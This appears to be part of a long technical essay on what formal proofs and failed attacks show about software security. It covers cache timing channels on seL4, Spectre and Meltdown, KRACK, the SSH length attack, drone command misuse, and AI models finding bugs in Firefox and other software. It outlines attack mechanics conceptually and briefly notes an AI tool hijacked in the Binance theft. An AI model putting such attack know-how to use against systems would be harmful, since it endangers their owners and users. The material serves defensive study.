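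Selective searching can't explain the CompCert result, because the same tool found faults in the same part of every other compiler. It also doesn't easily explain why the other faults were so concentrated. In the distributed systems, the interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically a few hundred lines, and all 16 faults were there or in the libraries and runtime directly beneath. In HACL\*, most of the bugs were in stubs that made up little more than 1% of the C code, even though developers at Mozilla and elsewhere had also reviewed and tested the rest.

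The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong claim about proved code but only a weak one about verified products. It also suggests that attackers and defenders should both look for faults outside the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that tests only the interfaces, specifications and verification tools, and it detects 13 of the 16 faults they had found. An attacker could build similar tools.

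## How attackers get round a proof that holds

Some attacks on proved software need no coding mistake. In a 2014 experiment, one program running on seL4 sent another about 2,400 bits a second, although the kernel had given them no means of communicating. The kernel met its specification, but the programs signalled through the processor's cache, which the proof's model of the machine leaves out.

Even when every theorem is true, attackers can also exploit a step missing from the model of a protocol, a command the system is supposed to obey, or an employee they can fool.

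### How a shared cache leaks secrets

A processor reads data from its cache much faster than from main memory, and any program can time the difference. When two programs take turns on one processor, each pushes some of the other's data out of the cache. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, describe how a spy typically exploits this:

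1. The spy reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. The other program runs, and its data replaces some of the spy's.
3. The spy reads its memory again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used.

Engineers call a route by which one program leaks information to another a covert channel if the leaking program is malicious and does so on purpose, and a side channel if it leaks unintentionally. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) reproduced a side-channel attack on the encryption program GnuPG, with the spy program running on a different core of the same processor. Each time GnuPG squared a number during decryption, the spy program detected activity in one part of the cache. A long gap between squarings meant a 1 in the secret key, and a short gap meant a 0.

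seL4's confidentiality theorem can't rule this out. As Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) explain in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, the verification has no concept of time.

The seL4 researchers Cock, Ge and colleagues therefore measured the leak in *The Last Mile* (2014), collecting 2,000 hours of observations on six processors. A sender pushed a chosen number of the receiver's blocks out of the cache, and the receiver counted how many blocks it could read before its turn ended. The count fell as the sender pushed out more blocks. On a Samsung Exynos chip, the receiver made 333 observations a second, each carrying about 7 bits.

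They tried two countermeasures. Under instruction-based scheduling, the kernel ends a program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. A slowed receiver gets a longer turn and reaches the same count, so it can't detect the slowdown unless it has another clock. With cache colouring, the kernel gives the two programs areas of memory that use different parts of the cache. The table shows the leak in bits per second on four of the chips.

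| Chip and year of release | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| DM3730 (2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Exynos4412 (2012) | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Both defences did worst on the newest chip, the Exynos, which ends a turn slightly late. The delay depends on how often the receiver has to wait for main memory, and the sender controls how often that happens. Colouring left a smaller leak, partly because the programs still shared the TLB, the store of recent address translations. Clearing the TLB at every switch only reduced the leak from 27 to 25 bits a second, and Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the rest. At that rate, a cooperating sender could leak a 1,024-bit key in a little over 40 seconds. An attacker with an unwitting victim would probably learn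 less, although the researchers say they can't be certain.

A timing attack can also work from another continent. In one experiment, a server running a vulnerable version of the encryption library OpenSSL took slightly longer to reject one kind of doctored packet than another. An attacker in Oregon could tell which packet a machine in Sydney had processed a little over 60% of the time from a single observation, compared with 50% by guessing. OpenSSL's official fix, which tried to make the processing time constant, still let an attacker on an adjacent machine guess right 62% of the time. Holding back each reply until a scheduled moment lowered that to 57% and was faster than the official fix.

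### Spectre and Meltdown

In December 2016, Ge, Yarom and colleagues warned in *Your Processor Leaks Information* that any part of a processor that stores traces of past activity and affects later speed could leak information. Their examples included branch predictors, which predict the path a program will take next. Thirteen months later, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that used such hardware to read memory that should have been inaccessible.

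Both attacks exploit the way a modern processor works ahead. Instead of waiting for the result of a check, it predicts the result and carries on, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the danger with a line of C:

`if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }`

One could prove that this line never delivers a value from beyond the end of the array. In a Spectre attack, the attacker first supplies valid values of `i` until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supplies one that is too large. The processor reads past the end of the array before it finishes the check. If the code that follows uses the stolen value to choose another address to read, the second read leaves a trace in the cache. The processor then cancels both reads but doesn't remove the trace, and the attacker finds it by timing memory reads.

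Spectre also made covert channels more dangerous. Many people had considered them a minor threat because they needed a malicious program inside the system to send the data. Spectre can make a benign program send it, so the system's owner can no longer rely on checking that the program isn't malicious.

Meltdown does not depend on the victim's code. On the affected processors, mostly Intel's, an attacker's program could try to read the kernel's memory directly. The processor blocked the read, but only after using the forbidden value in instructions it ran before finishing the check, which again left a trace in the cache.

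On Christmas Day 2017, while Linux developers were already working to hide their kernel from ordinary programs, Corey Richardson wrote to the seL4 mailing list that seL4 probably wasn't affected. Meltdown became public nine days later, and seL4 did need a defence on vulnerable Intel processors, because its 64-bit x86 version had kept the kernel's data in every program's address space, marked as off limits. The developers added a build option that leaves only a small part of the kernel there, and other options that restrict or clear the branch predictor to defend against Spectre.

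seL4's theorems still held after Spectre and Meltdown were discovered. seL4 had no confidentiality proof for x86, and its confidentiality proof for Arm excluded timing. Its integrity proof was unaffected because Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read memory but not change it.

In a row-hammer attack, an attacker accesses one row of a memory chip very rapidly, which can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. Murray and van Oorschot point out that formal models depend on the usually unstated assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

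### Time protection

Operating systems already stop programs from reading each other's memory. Ge and colleagues proposed that they should also stop programs from affecting each other's speed, and called this time protection. They built it into an experimental version of seL4. Programs belong to security domains, and the design has five requirements:

1. When a core switches domains, the kernel clears the caches, predictors and other stored state inside that core.
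2. Each domain has its own copy of the kernel. Otherwise, a program could signal by choosing which kernel calls to make, since each call leaves different kernel code in the cache.
3. The kernel reads the little data that its copies still share in the same way at every switch.
4. The kernel always waits for the longest time that clearing could take. Without this delay, a sender could signal by making the clearing slow or fast.
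5. A device belonging to one domain can't interrupt another.

The larger caches outside the core take too long to clear, so the kernel colours them. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the size of a memory page and w is the number of places in the cache where each item can go. With 4 KiB pages, the Exynos chip's 1 MiB outer cache, which has w = 16, gives the kernel 16 colours to divide among the domains. The small inner caches often have only one colour, so the kernel has to clear them.

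On an Arm processor, these measures closed every channel the researchers tested. On an Intel processor from 2013, one channel still leaked 0.05 bits per observation, down from 2.7. The researchers suspect the prefetcher, which fetches data a program is likely to need next. Software could not reset it. Colouring slowed most of their test programs by less than 1% on Arm and less than 2% on Intel.

Complete protection therefore needs different hardware. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* that software can divide the outer caches efficiently, but not the state inside a core. Researchers at ETH Zurich and UNSW Sydney added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets everything inside the core that programs can't see directly, then waits for a set time. It closed all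 the known channels on that processor and enlarged the chip by 0.4%. Faster processors, which execute instructions out of order, hold much more hidden state. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, adapted the method to one of these, reducing its performance by 1.0%.

The seL4 researchers once thought it infeasible to prove that a system has no timing channels, because timing depends on the exact order of memory accesses, which manufacturers deliberately leave unspecified. Buckley and colleagues avoid this problem by recording every address a domain might touch, regardless of order. If all those addresses lie within the domain's own share of memory, no order of accesses can affect another domain's timing. Their theorem guarantees time protection for any system that keeps to its recorded addresses, provided the hardware meets a stated contract. It covers only a single core and domains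 that don't communicate.

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the first condition. Work stopped when an Australian grant ran out and restarted in January 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, according to *Time Protection*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's project page. In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the team had abandoned its first plan, which was to record the addresses as the kernel ran. This had broken the existing proofs, and at least 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others. The team is now trying to prove that references between kernel objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses.

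Domains that need to communicate can also leak information through the cache. Suppose one domain may send data to another through shared memory but must receive nothing back. When the second domain reads the data, it changes what is in the cache, and the first can detect this by timing. Copying the data between separate areas closes the channel but adds 19–34% overhead for each page of memory. The team is now testing a cache that the kernel can divide and clear one part at a time. A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add fence.t to the standard, and the German company PlanV will verify the circuit that implements it. Even if all this succeeds, an attacker near the machine could still measure its power use or radio emissions, which the project doesn't cover.

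### Steps missing from protocol models

A model of a protocol can also leave out a step that every real device performs. Under WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi in 2017, a laptop joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part.

Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that contradicts neither claim. When the laptop receives the third message, it sends the fourth and then installs the key. If an attacker blocked the fourth message, the access point sent the third again, and many devices reinstalled the key. This reset the counter that numbers the encrypted packets.

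WPA2 uses the key and the counter to produce a string of bits, K, and combines it with each packet by the operation ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. After the reset, two different packets, P₁ and P₂, get the same K. The eavesdropper sees P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, and combining them cancels K:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Repeating the third message of the WPA2 handshake can make a device reinstall its key and reuse the same keystream. An attacker who can guess one packet can then work out another encrypted with that keystream. The key stays secret throughout, as Changhua He and colleagues had proved, but their model had no rule about when or how often a device installs it. Windows and iOS escaped this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard.

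SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control computers remotely, had a similar gap. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved that several variants of its encryption were secure. In their model, each encrypted message arrived whole, but on a real network it arrives in pieces. SSH encrypts the message's length too, so the receiver has to decrypt the first block to learn it.

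In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered text from encrypted SSH sessions, using an attack that the security proof had appeared to rule out. They took an encrypted block from earlier in a session and sent it as the start of a new message. The receiver decrypted the block and read its first 32 bits as the message's length. The attackers then added data a little at a time until the receiver had enough to check the message, found it invalid and closed the connection. The amount of data they had sent revealed the length, and from that they could work out 32 bits of the original text. OpenSSH, the most popular version of SSH, rejected most lengths as implausible, so the attack succeeded only about once in 262,144 tries, and each failure ended the connection.

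### Permitted commands and deceived people

An attacker may not need anything as obscure as a cache if the system accepts the attacker's orders. HACMS, the DARPA programme that put seL4 on a drone, treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, consider an attacker who controls the ground station, such as a disgruntled employee, and describe three ways to misuse valid commands:

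- The attacker opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. The manual for the ArduPilot autopilot forbids this, but the software didn't check.
- The attacker changes flight settings within their permitted ranges. The PX4 autopilot lets an operator raise the maximum pitch rate to 1,800 degrees a second. When two other settings were high, the drone crashed at 221, just above the default limit of 220.
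- The attacker sends more waypoints than announced. The autopilot stores the extra ones and may fly to them on a later mission. An ordinary pilot discovered this by accident.

HACMS researchers proved that every valid message reaching their quadcopter would eventually get to the motor controller. This includes malicious orders, so the theorem would help an attacker who could send valid messages.

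Amorim and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each command against the drone's current state, with seL4 preventing the rest of the software from bypassing it. In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks. The average delay for a PX4 message rose from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds, and nearly all of the increase came from the separation between components. But someone has to decide which commands are unsafe, and that can depend on the situation. A skilled pilot might deliberately break the parachute rule to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

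People with legitimate access are a similar weakness. In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). Futurism's November 2026 report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (*The Jerusalem Post*, 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argued that the tool was Binance's own and was the only new element in the attack.

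The theft shows where a proof about code would have been of limited use, though it is not evidence against any particular theorem. A program can enforce permissions perfectly and still carry out the commands of a thief who has taken over something with permission to act. A proved kernel could have restricted what the hijacked tool could reach, but only if Binance had given the tool narrow permissions.

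### What a list of assumptions is worth

Critics and defenders of proof disagree about what such attacks show. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot argued in 2017, much as Fetzer had, that a proof holds only for a model. The seL4 Foundation replies that assumptions are "not limitations or problems". Reviewers can use a complete list of assumptions to see where faults can remain, and verifiers could in theory prove every assumption on seL4's current list. Other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management, and the seL4 team proved an earlier version of its boot code. The foundation accepts, however, that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

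Herley and van Oorschot wrote that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates doubt on the assumptions, and Klein has described the seL4 proof in much the same way. They would disagree mainly about whether anyone can list all the assumptions.

seL4's history gives the defenders some support. Its developers stated that their proof excluded timing and measured the leaks more than three years before Spectre. When they finished the confidentiality proof in 2012, they also warned that it might miss a processor register that the kernel never reads and forgets to clear. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons found almost exactly this on a processor that the proof already covered. Arm processors keep a hidden marker that helps programs share data safely. The kernel didn't clear it when switching programs, so one program could use it to signal to another. The team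 then used a detailed model of the processor to search by proof for any other state of this kind.

The WPA2 and SSH cases support the critics, because the assumptions that failed there were never listed. The WPA2 model by Changhua He and colleagues had no key installation step, so it assumed, without stating it, that a device installs a key only once. A reader can find such an omission only by comparing the model with a real device, which is hard even for experts. One proof about Arm processors assumes that an attacker can't measure time, but a reader has to infer this from what its 7,000-line model leaves out. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it.

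The defenders also claim that verifiers can prove assumptions away, and this has held up fairly well once someone has found the gap. In 2010 Paterson and Watson proved a version of SSH secure in a model where messages arrive in pieces. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger proved the repaired WPA2 secure in a model that includes key installation. But both proofs came after the attacks, too late to prevent them. Time protection has taken much longer, and it replaces the assumption that no timing channels exist with the assumption that the processor satisfies a contract. This is still an improvement, because engineers can check a processor against a contract.

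Murray and van Oorschot also ask how much value a proof keeps after one of its assumptions fails. They don't know how to measure this, but they doubt that the value disappears entirely. The attacks on WPA2 and seL4 support their view. A KRACK attacker reads some traffic but never learns the key the devices agreed on, and a Meltdown attacker can read the kernel's memory but not write to it. Row-hammer does more damage because almost every theorem about software depends on memory keeping its contents.

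### Who found these attacks

As far as the public record shows, researchers found nearly all of these weaknesses before penetration testers did. Academics discovered the SSH attack and used fuzzers to find two of the three drone attacks. seL4's own developers measured its cache leaks. Vanhoef was checking a claim for another paper when he noticed the line in OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Several teams found Spectre and Meltdown independently, including Google's Project Zero, whose members are paid to look for weaknesses in widely used products.

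These researchers' success suggests that an ordinary penetration test is a poor way to find such problems. Cock and colleagues spent twelve months collecting data, while a hired tester usually has days or weeks and an agreed list of targets. The researchers' success does not show that proof finds such problems better than attack does, because most of them worked by attacking. Someone may have known about some of these attacks earlier, since testers' reports are mostly confidential and intelligence agencies rarely publish what they find.

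## What a failed attack shows

When a hired team spends two weeks attacking a system and doesn't get in, the system's owner wants to know how reassuring that is. Engineers can answer a similar question exactly for accidental breakdowns, but their answer is of little use against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a program fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the luckier such a run would be. Statisticians commonly set the limit at 5% and look for the value of *p* at which

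(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the program fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000.

Even for accidental failures, the rule can require an impractical amount of testing. If a software failure could bring down an airliner, aviation authorities want it to happen less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody could measure such reliability in practice. They also rejected combining several separately written versions of a program, because the versions may fail on the same inputs, and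 showing that they don't would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year. Suppose an engineer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate watches it run for *t* hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the chance of it running for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failures, the engineer should give the program only an even chance of running for another year without one.

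These results assume that test inputs arrive in the same proportions as inputs in real use. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on how often users will run into a failing input, but attackers don't pick inputs in those proportions. A million random tests of the length-field program with no failures would correctly put its failure rate below 3 in a million, but an attacker needs only one message that makes it fail. To protect against attackers, the owner needs to know whether any failing input exists and how hard it is to find.

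One could count attackers instead of inputs, so that each hired team is one trial. If all *n* teams fail, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar teams that would get in is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After one failure, the owner can be 95% confident only that fewer than 95% of similar teams would get in. Ten failures lower the limit to 26%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%. DARPA's HACMS programme hired one red team. Real attackers also differ from hired teams, so even 299 failures would be evidence only about people like the testers.

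### Anderson's calculation

A defender can also search for faults, hoping to find the one an attacker would find before the attacker does. Anderson estimated the odds of this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He supposes that a large product, such as Windows 2000, has a million bugs, and that a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in his spare time and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, works for the British Army and has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments.

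A tester meets some bug or other once every 1,000 hours, because there are a million of them, so Paddy can expect to find one in his first year. Anderson's printed figure for Brian is 10 million hours a year, but his results only work with 100 million. They have Brian finding 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. At 10 million hours, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs and have roughly a 1% chance. With the larger figure, the probability that Brian has found Paddy's bug is

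1 − e^(−100,000,000/1,000,000,000) = 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095.

Brian works 100,000 times as many hours as Paddy, yet he has only about a 10% chance of finding Paddy's bug in a year. Anderson says Brian will find it after ten years, but the formula gives only a 63% chance. By then Paddy will have found about ten bugs, and Brian has about a 1% chance of knowing them all.

The result depends on several premises. If there are *N* bugs, each turning up at rate λ, and the attacker and defender search for *A* and *D* hours, the attacker can expect to find

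*N*λ*A* × e^(−λ*D*)

bugs that the defender has missed. One premise is that *N* is very large. With ten bugs instead of a million, Paddy would expect to find one every 100,000 years. Anderson therefore lists a small security-critical core as one way out of the trap, though he doubted that software companies would offer one, because it would make life harder for the people who write applications. He also considers the possibility that only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy merely needs 100 helpers. A more promising escape is a single repair that removes many bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents a common kind of memory error.

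Anderson also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. If difficulty varies, the side that searches more gains. For example, if 1,000 of the million bugs were a thousand times easier to find, Paddy would expect to find two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. But Brian's testers would have met each easy bug about 100 times, so they would almost certainly have found them all, and only Paddy's hard bug would be likely to be of any use to him.

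The calculation also assumes that Paddy and Brian search independently. If both use the same tool in the same way, Brian can run it first and repair whatever it finds. If Paddy has a method that Brian lacks, λ is higher for Paddy than for Brian, and Brian's hours of searching give even less protection against Paddy than Anderson supposed.

### Whether faults run out

The calculation applies to a defender who has found only a small share of the bugs. Many years of repairs might make the rest scarce. Rescorla doubted this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, because the data could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for long periods. If so, repairs have hardly reduced the number left for attackers to find.

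In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority. They followed it through 15 versions over seven and a half years. At the end, 61% of the code was older than the study and had not changed during it, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there from the start. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old vulnerabilities less often over time, but the decline was slow, and half of them lasted at least 2.6 years.

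Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, up to 2020, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

A drop in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and found that the number of repairs rose and fell with the number of people making them. Reports may also drop because everyone is using a method that has already found most of what it can.

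### The cost of the next discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the returns from fuzzing diminish. They collected more than four CPU-years of data from two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, running on almost 300 open-source programs. They then rescaled the timings to calculate what a faster fuzzer would have achieved, treating a doubling of speed as equivalent to doubling the number of machines.

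With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. Finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, and each additional bug may require doubling the number again. A fuzzer quickly finds the bugs that many inputs trigger. Far fewer inputs trigger the remaining bugs, so it has to try many more inputs to find the next one.

Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google no longer finds bugs by running a fuzzer on 25,000 machines. It uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another. Even with 250 million machines, the attacker would find no more than five.

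This is far better for the defender than Anderson's calculation, in which an attacker with a tiny fraction of the defender's time finds something new every year. The main difference is that Anderson assumed every bug was equally hard to find, while the bugs real fuzzers look for vary enormously in difficulty. A large fuzzing campaign that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that a similar campaign with the same fuzzer will find little. But Böhme and Falk's result doesn't cover an attacker who uses another method, which may still find bugs easily.

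### What AI search found in 2026

That is roughly what happened to Firefox. Mozilla had been fuzzing it for years and in 2025 was fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits one Anthropic model with finding 271 of them.

Mozilla's software gives the model a section of code, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can run its tests, so it can discard guesses that don't work and demonstrate the bug to engineers rather than only claim that it exists. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files.

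One of the bugs they found was 15 years old, and another was 20. A third occurred when a table had more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit field much as the bad lengths overflow the 32-bit sum. Fuzzers had missed it for years because it also required an unusual setting for table cells.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox confines web pages in a restricted process. Mozilla also bases its ratings on the kind of crash and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Even so, fuzzing had missed these bugs for years, so its failure to find them was poor evidence that Firefox didn't contain them.

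AI search can leave faults behind too. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, had early access to OpenAI's bug finder and fixed everything it reported. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), Anthropic's scanner then produced 372 more reports in one night, none of which looked like a false alarm. The later search used a newer model and different supporting software, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two companies. But it shows that a maintainer can fix everything one AI system reports and still have hundreds of bugs that another can find.

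Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes it possible to estimate how much a clean result is worth. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program is supposed to follow, often without a crash, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes won't notice it. The researchers took 21 known bugs from a database, an image library and two compression libraries, and gave AI models the code as it was before the repair. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports how many a model called Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered with each method:

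| Method | Code only | Code and the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to argue informally that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| The model guides a fuzzer | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| The model guides symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed |

Telling the model what the program should do helped a lot. This suggests that writing a precise specification is worthwhile even for people who never intend to prove that their program meets it, because it also improves their testing.

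The model mattered as much as the method. When the researchers had nine models review the code without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Suppose an owner thinks there is an even chance that some code contains a bug of this kind. If a searcher detects such bugs with probability *d* and finds nothing, the chance that the bug is there falls to

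(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

For Sonnet 4.5, with *d* = 1/21, this is 49%, so the owner has learned almost nothing from the clean result. For Mythos 5.2, with *d* = 15/21, it is 22%. These figures are rough because 21 bugs from four projects are a small sample, and some of the bugs may have been in the models' training data.

Repeating the search may not help much either, because a model may make the same mistake every time. The researchers already gave each method three attempts per bug. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a safety check in image-processing code that looks sound. An AI agent reads the check and accepts it as secure, but an exception for one "wildcard" image type lets a malicious file through. Running ten agents instead of one adds no assurance if they all overlook that exception.

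### Whether defenders can find the faults first

Galois, the company whose Ivory language HACMS used, thinks defenders can't keep up by patching bugs. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders have to find every bug, and that AI is making this old disadvantage dramatically worse. It recommends using AI to prove critical software correct instead. Galois works on verification tools, so it stands to benefit from that recommendation.

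The argument is strongest if attackers and defenders find different bugs, as Anderson assumed, but there is some evidence that the bugs they find overlap. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce a high percentage of the vulnerabilities that people had found in Firefox, although some may have been in its training data. This overlap can help defenders if they get the best models first. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers submit it. An attacker using the same model or a weaker one would then be searching new code after Mozilla had removed most of the bugs that model could find.

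Defenders have not found all the faults in major software so far. Six months after Mozilla's busiest month, Firefox 159 contained 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The drop from 423 does not show that the bugs are running out, because the earlier figure covers a whole month and the later one a single release. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, also report that Mozilla has sped up its releases and changed how it publishes advisories, and warn against using published counts to measure security.

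Stronger models also keep finding attacks that earlier searches missed. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had put together. One let an attacker run code on a Linux machine without any action by its user, and others worked against Chrome and Safari after a single click. Linux, Chrome and Safari are among the most heavily tested programs in the world.

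Even when AI finds the faults first, people have to check and repair them. In six months Anthropic's models flagged more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects, but the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, while radare2 has one maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that even Microsoft struggled to keep up. In 2001 Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would start filtering them out.

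A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the bug it fixed. Cheap AI also speeds up this comparison. The owner of a device that no longer receives updates may therefore be worse off after a defender finds a bug than before.

Defenders can also make undiscovered faults less useful to attackers. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that searched 25 open-source projects for code that attackers could reach unnecessarily. All eleven of the projects that required a login exposed some code to people who had not logged in. The models also found 94 combinations of settings that silently switched off a security control. One of these, which had been there for 21 years, made a server accept any client when it was supposed to accept only those with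 a valid certificate. If an owner closes off code that nobody needs, outsiders can't exploit the bugs in it, including those that no one has found. This is close to Anderson's idea of a single repair for many bugs, and it doesn't depend on finding the bugs before attackers do.

Well-staffed projects with early access to the strongest models can probably stay ahead of most attackers, but they can't expect to find every fault while their code is still changing and the models are improving. Small projects and owners who update slowly are likely to fall behind. Galois is therefore right that patching alone won't make large systems secure, but "defenders lose" is too sweeping.

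### When a failed attack is strong evidence

A failed attack is strong evidence that a system is sound if the attack would probably have succeeded against a faulty one. The six CPU-years of tests on CompCert meet this standard, because the same tool had found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler the researchers tried. Without that track record, an owner can't tell whether an attack failed because the system is sound or because the search was weak.

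The strength of the evidence from a failed attack also depends on the attackers' advantages. The HACMS red team had the source code, six weeks and full control of one partition, and still could not break out of it. An intruder who starts outside with less knowledge would probably find it harder. But a test in which low-skilled attackers fail after a few days is hardly evidence that a patient government would fail too.

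An owner learns more if the records show what the attackers tried and why it failed. JavaScript objects inherit much of their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. Researchers had escaped from Firefox's restricted process several times by altering prototypes in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that nobody could alter them, instead of repairing each escape separately. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed because of the change. The engineers had a reason to expect every attack of this kind to fail, and the logs showed that capable attackers had tried, which a report merely listing no escapes by that route would not have shown.

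Failed attacks can be the main evidence of security when the target is small and stays the same. Cryptographers had no proof that the standard cipher AES was hard to break when they adopted it, and relied largely on the failure of specialists' public attacks since 1998. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a way to recover a key with about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which was still far beyond any computer. Users could judge from this result how much safety margin remained. Software such as Firefox is much larger and changes every few weeks, so its owners have to repeat the attacks on new code and with new models.

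## What proof costs now that AI writes proofs

Software that changes every few weeks has also been impractical to verify, mainly because few owners could afford to verify even one small component, let alone do so again after each change. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published AI-written proofs about widely used software, at a scale no human team has attempted.

### What seL4 cost

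Klein and colleagues recorded the effort behind the 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for every line of C. About nine of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the other 11 went into seL4 itself. The team expected that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take only six person-years.

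seL4's proof was cheap by the standards of certified software. An industry rule of thumb put certification at EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria level, at $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4's 8,700 lines. But most software is neither certified nor small. The proof took 11 person-years, and at that rate a program of a million lines would need more than 1,200. It would probably need far more, because every operation in the program has to preserve every invariant.

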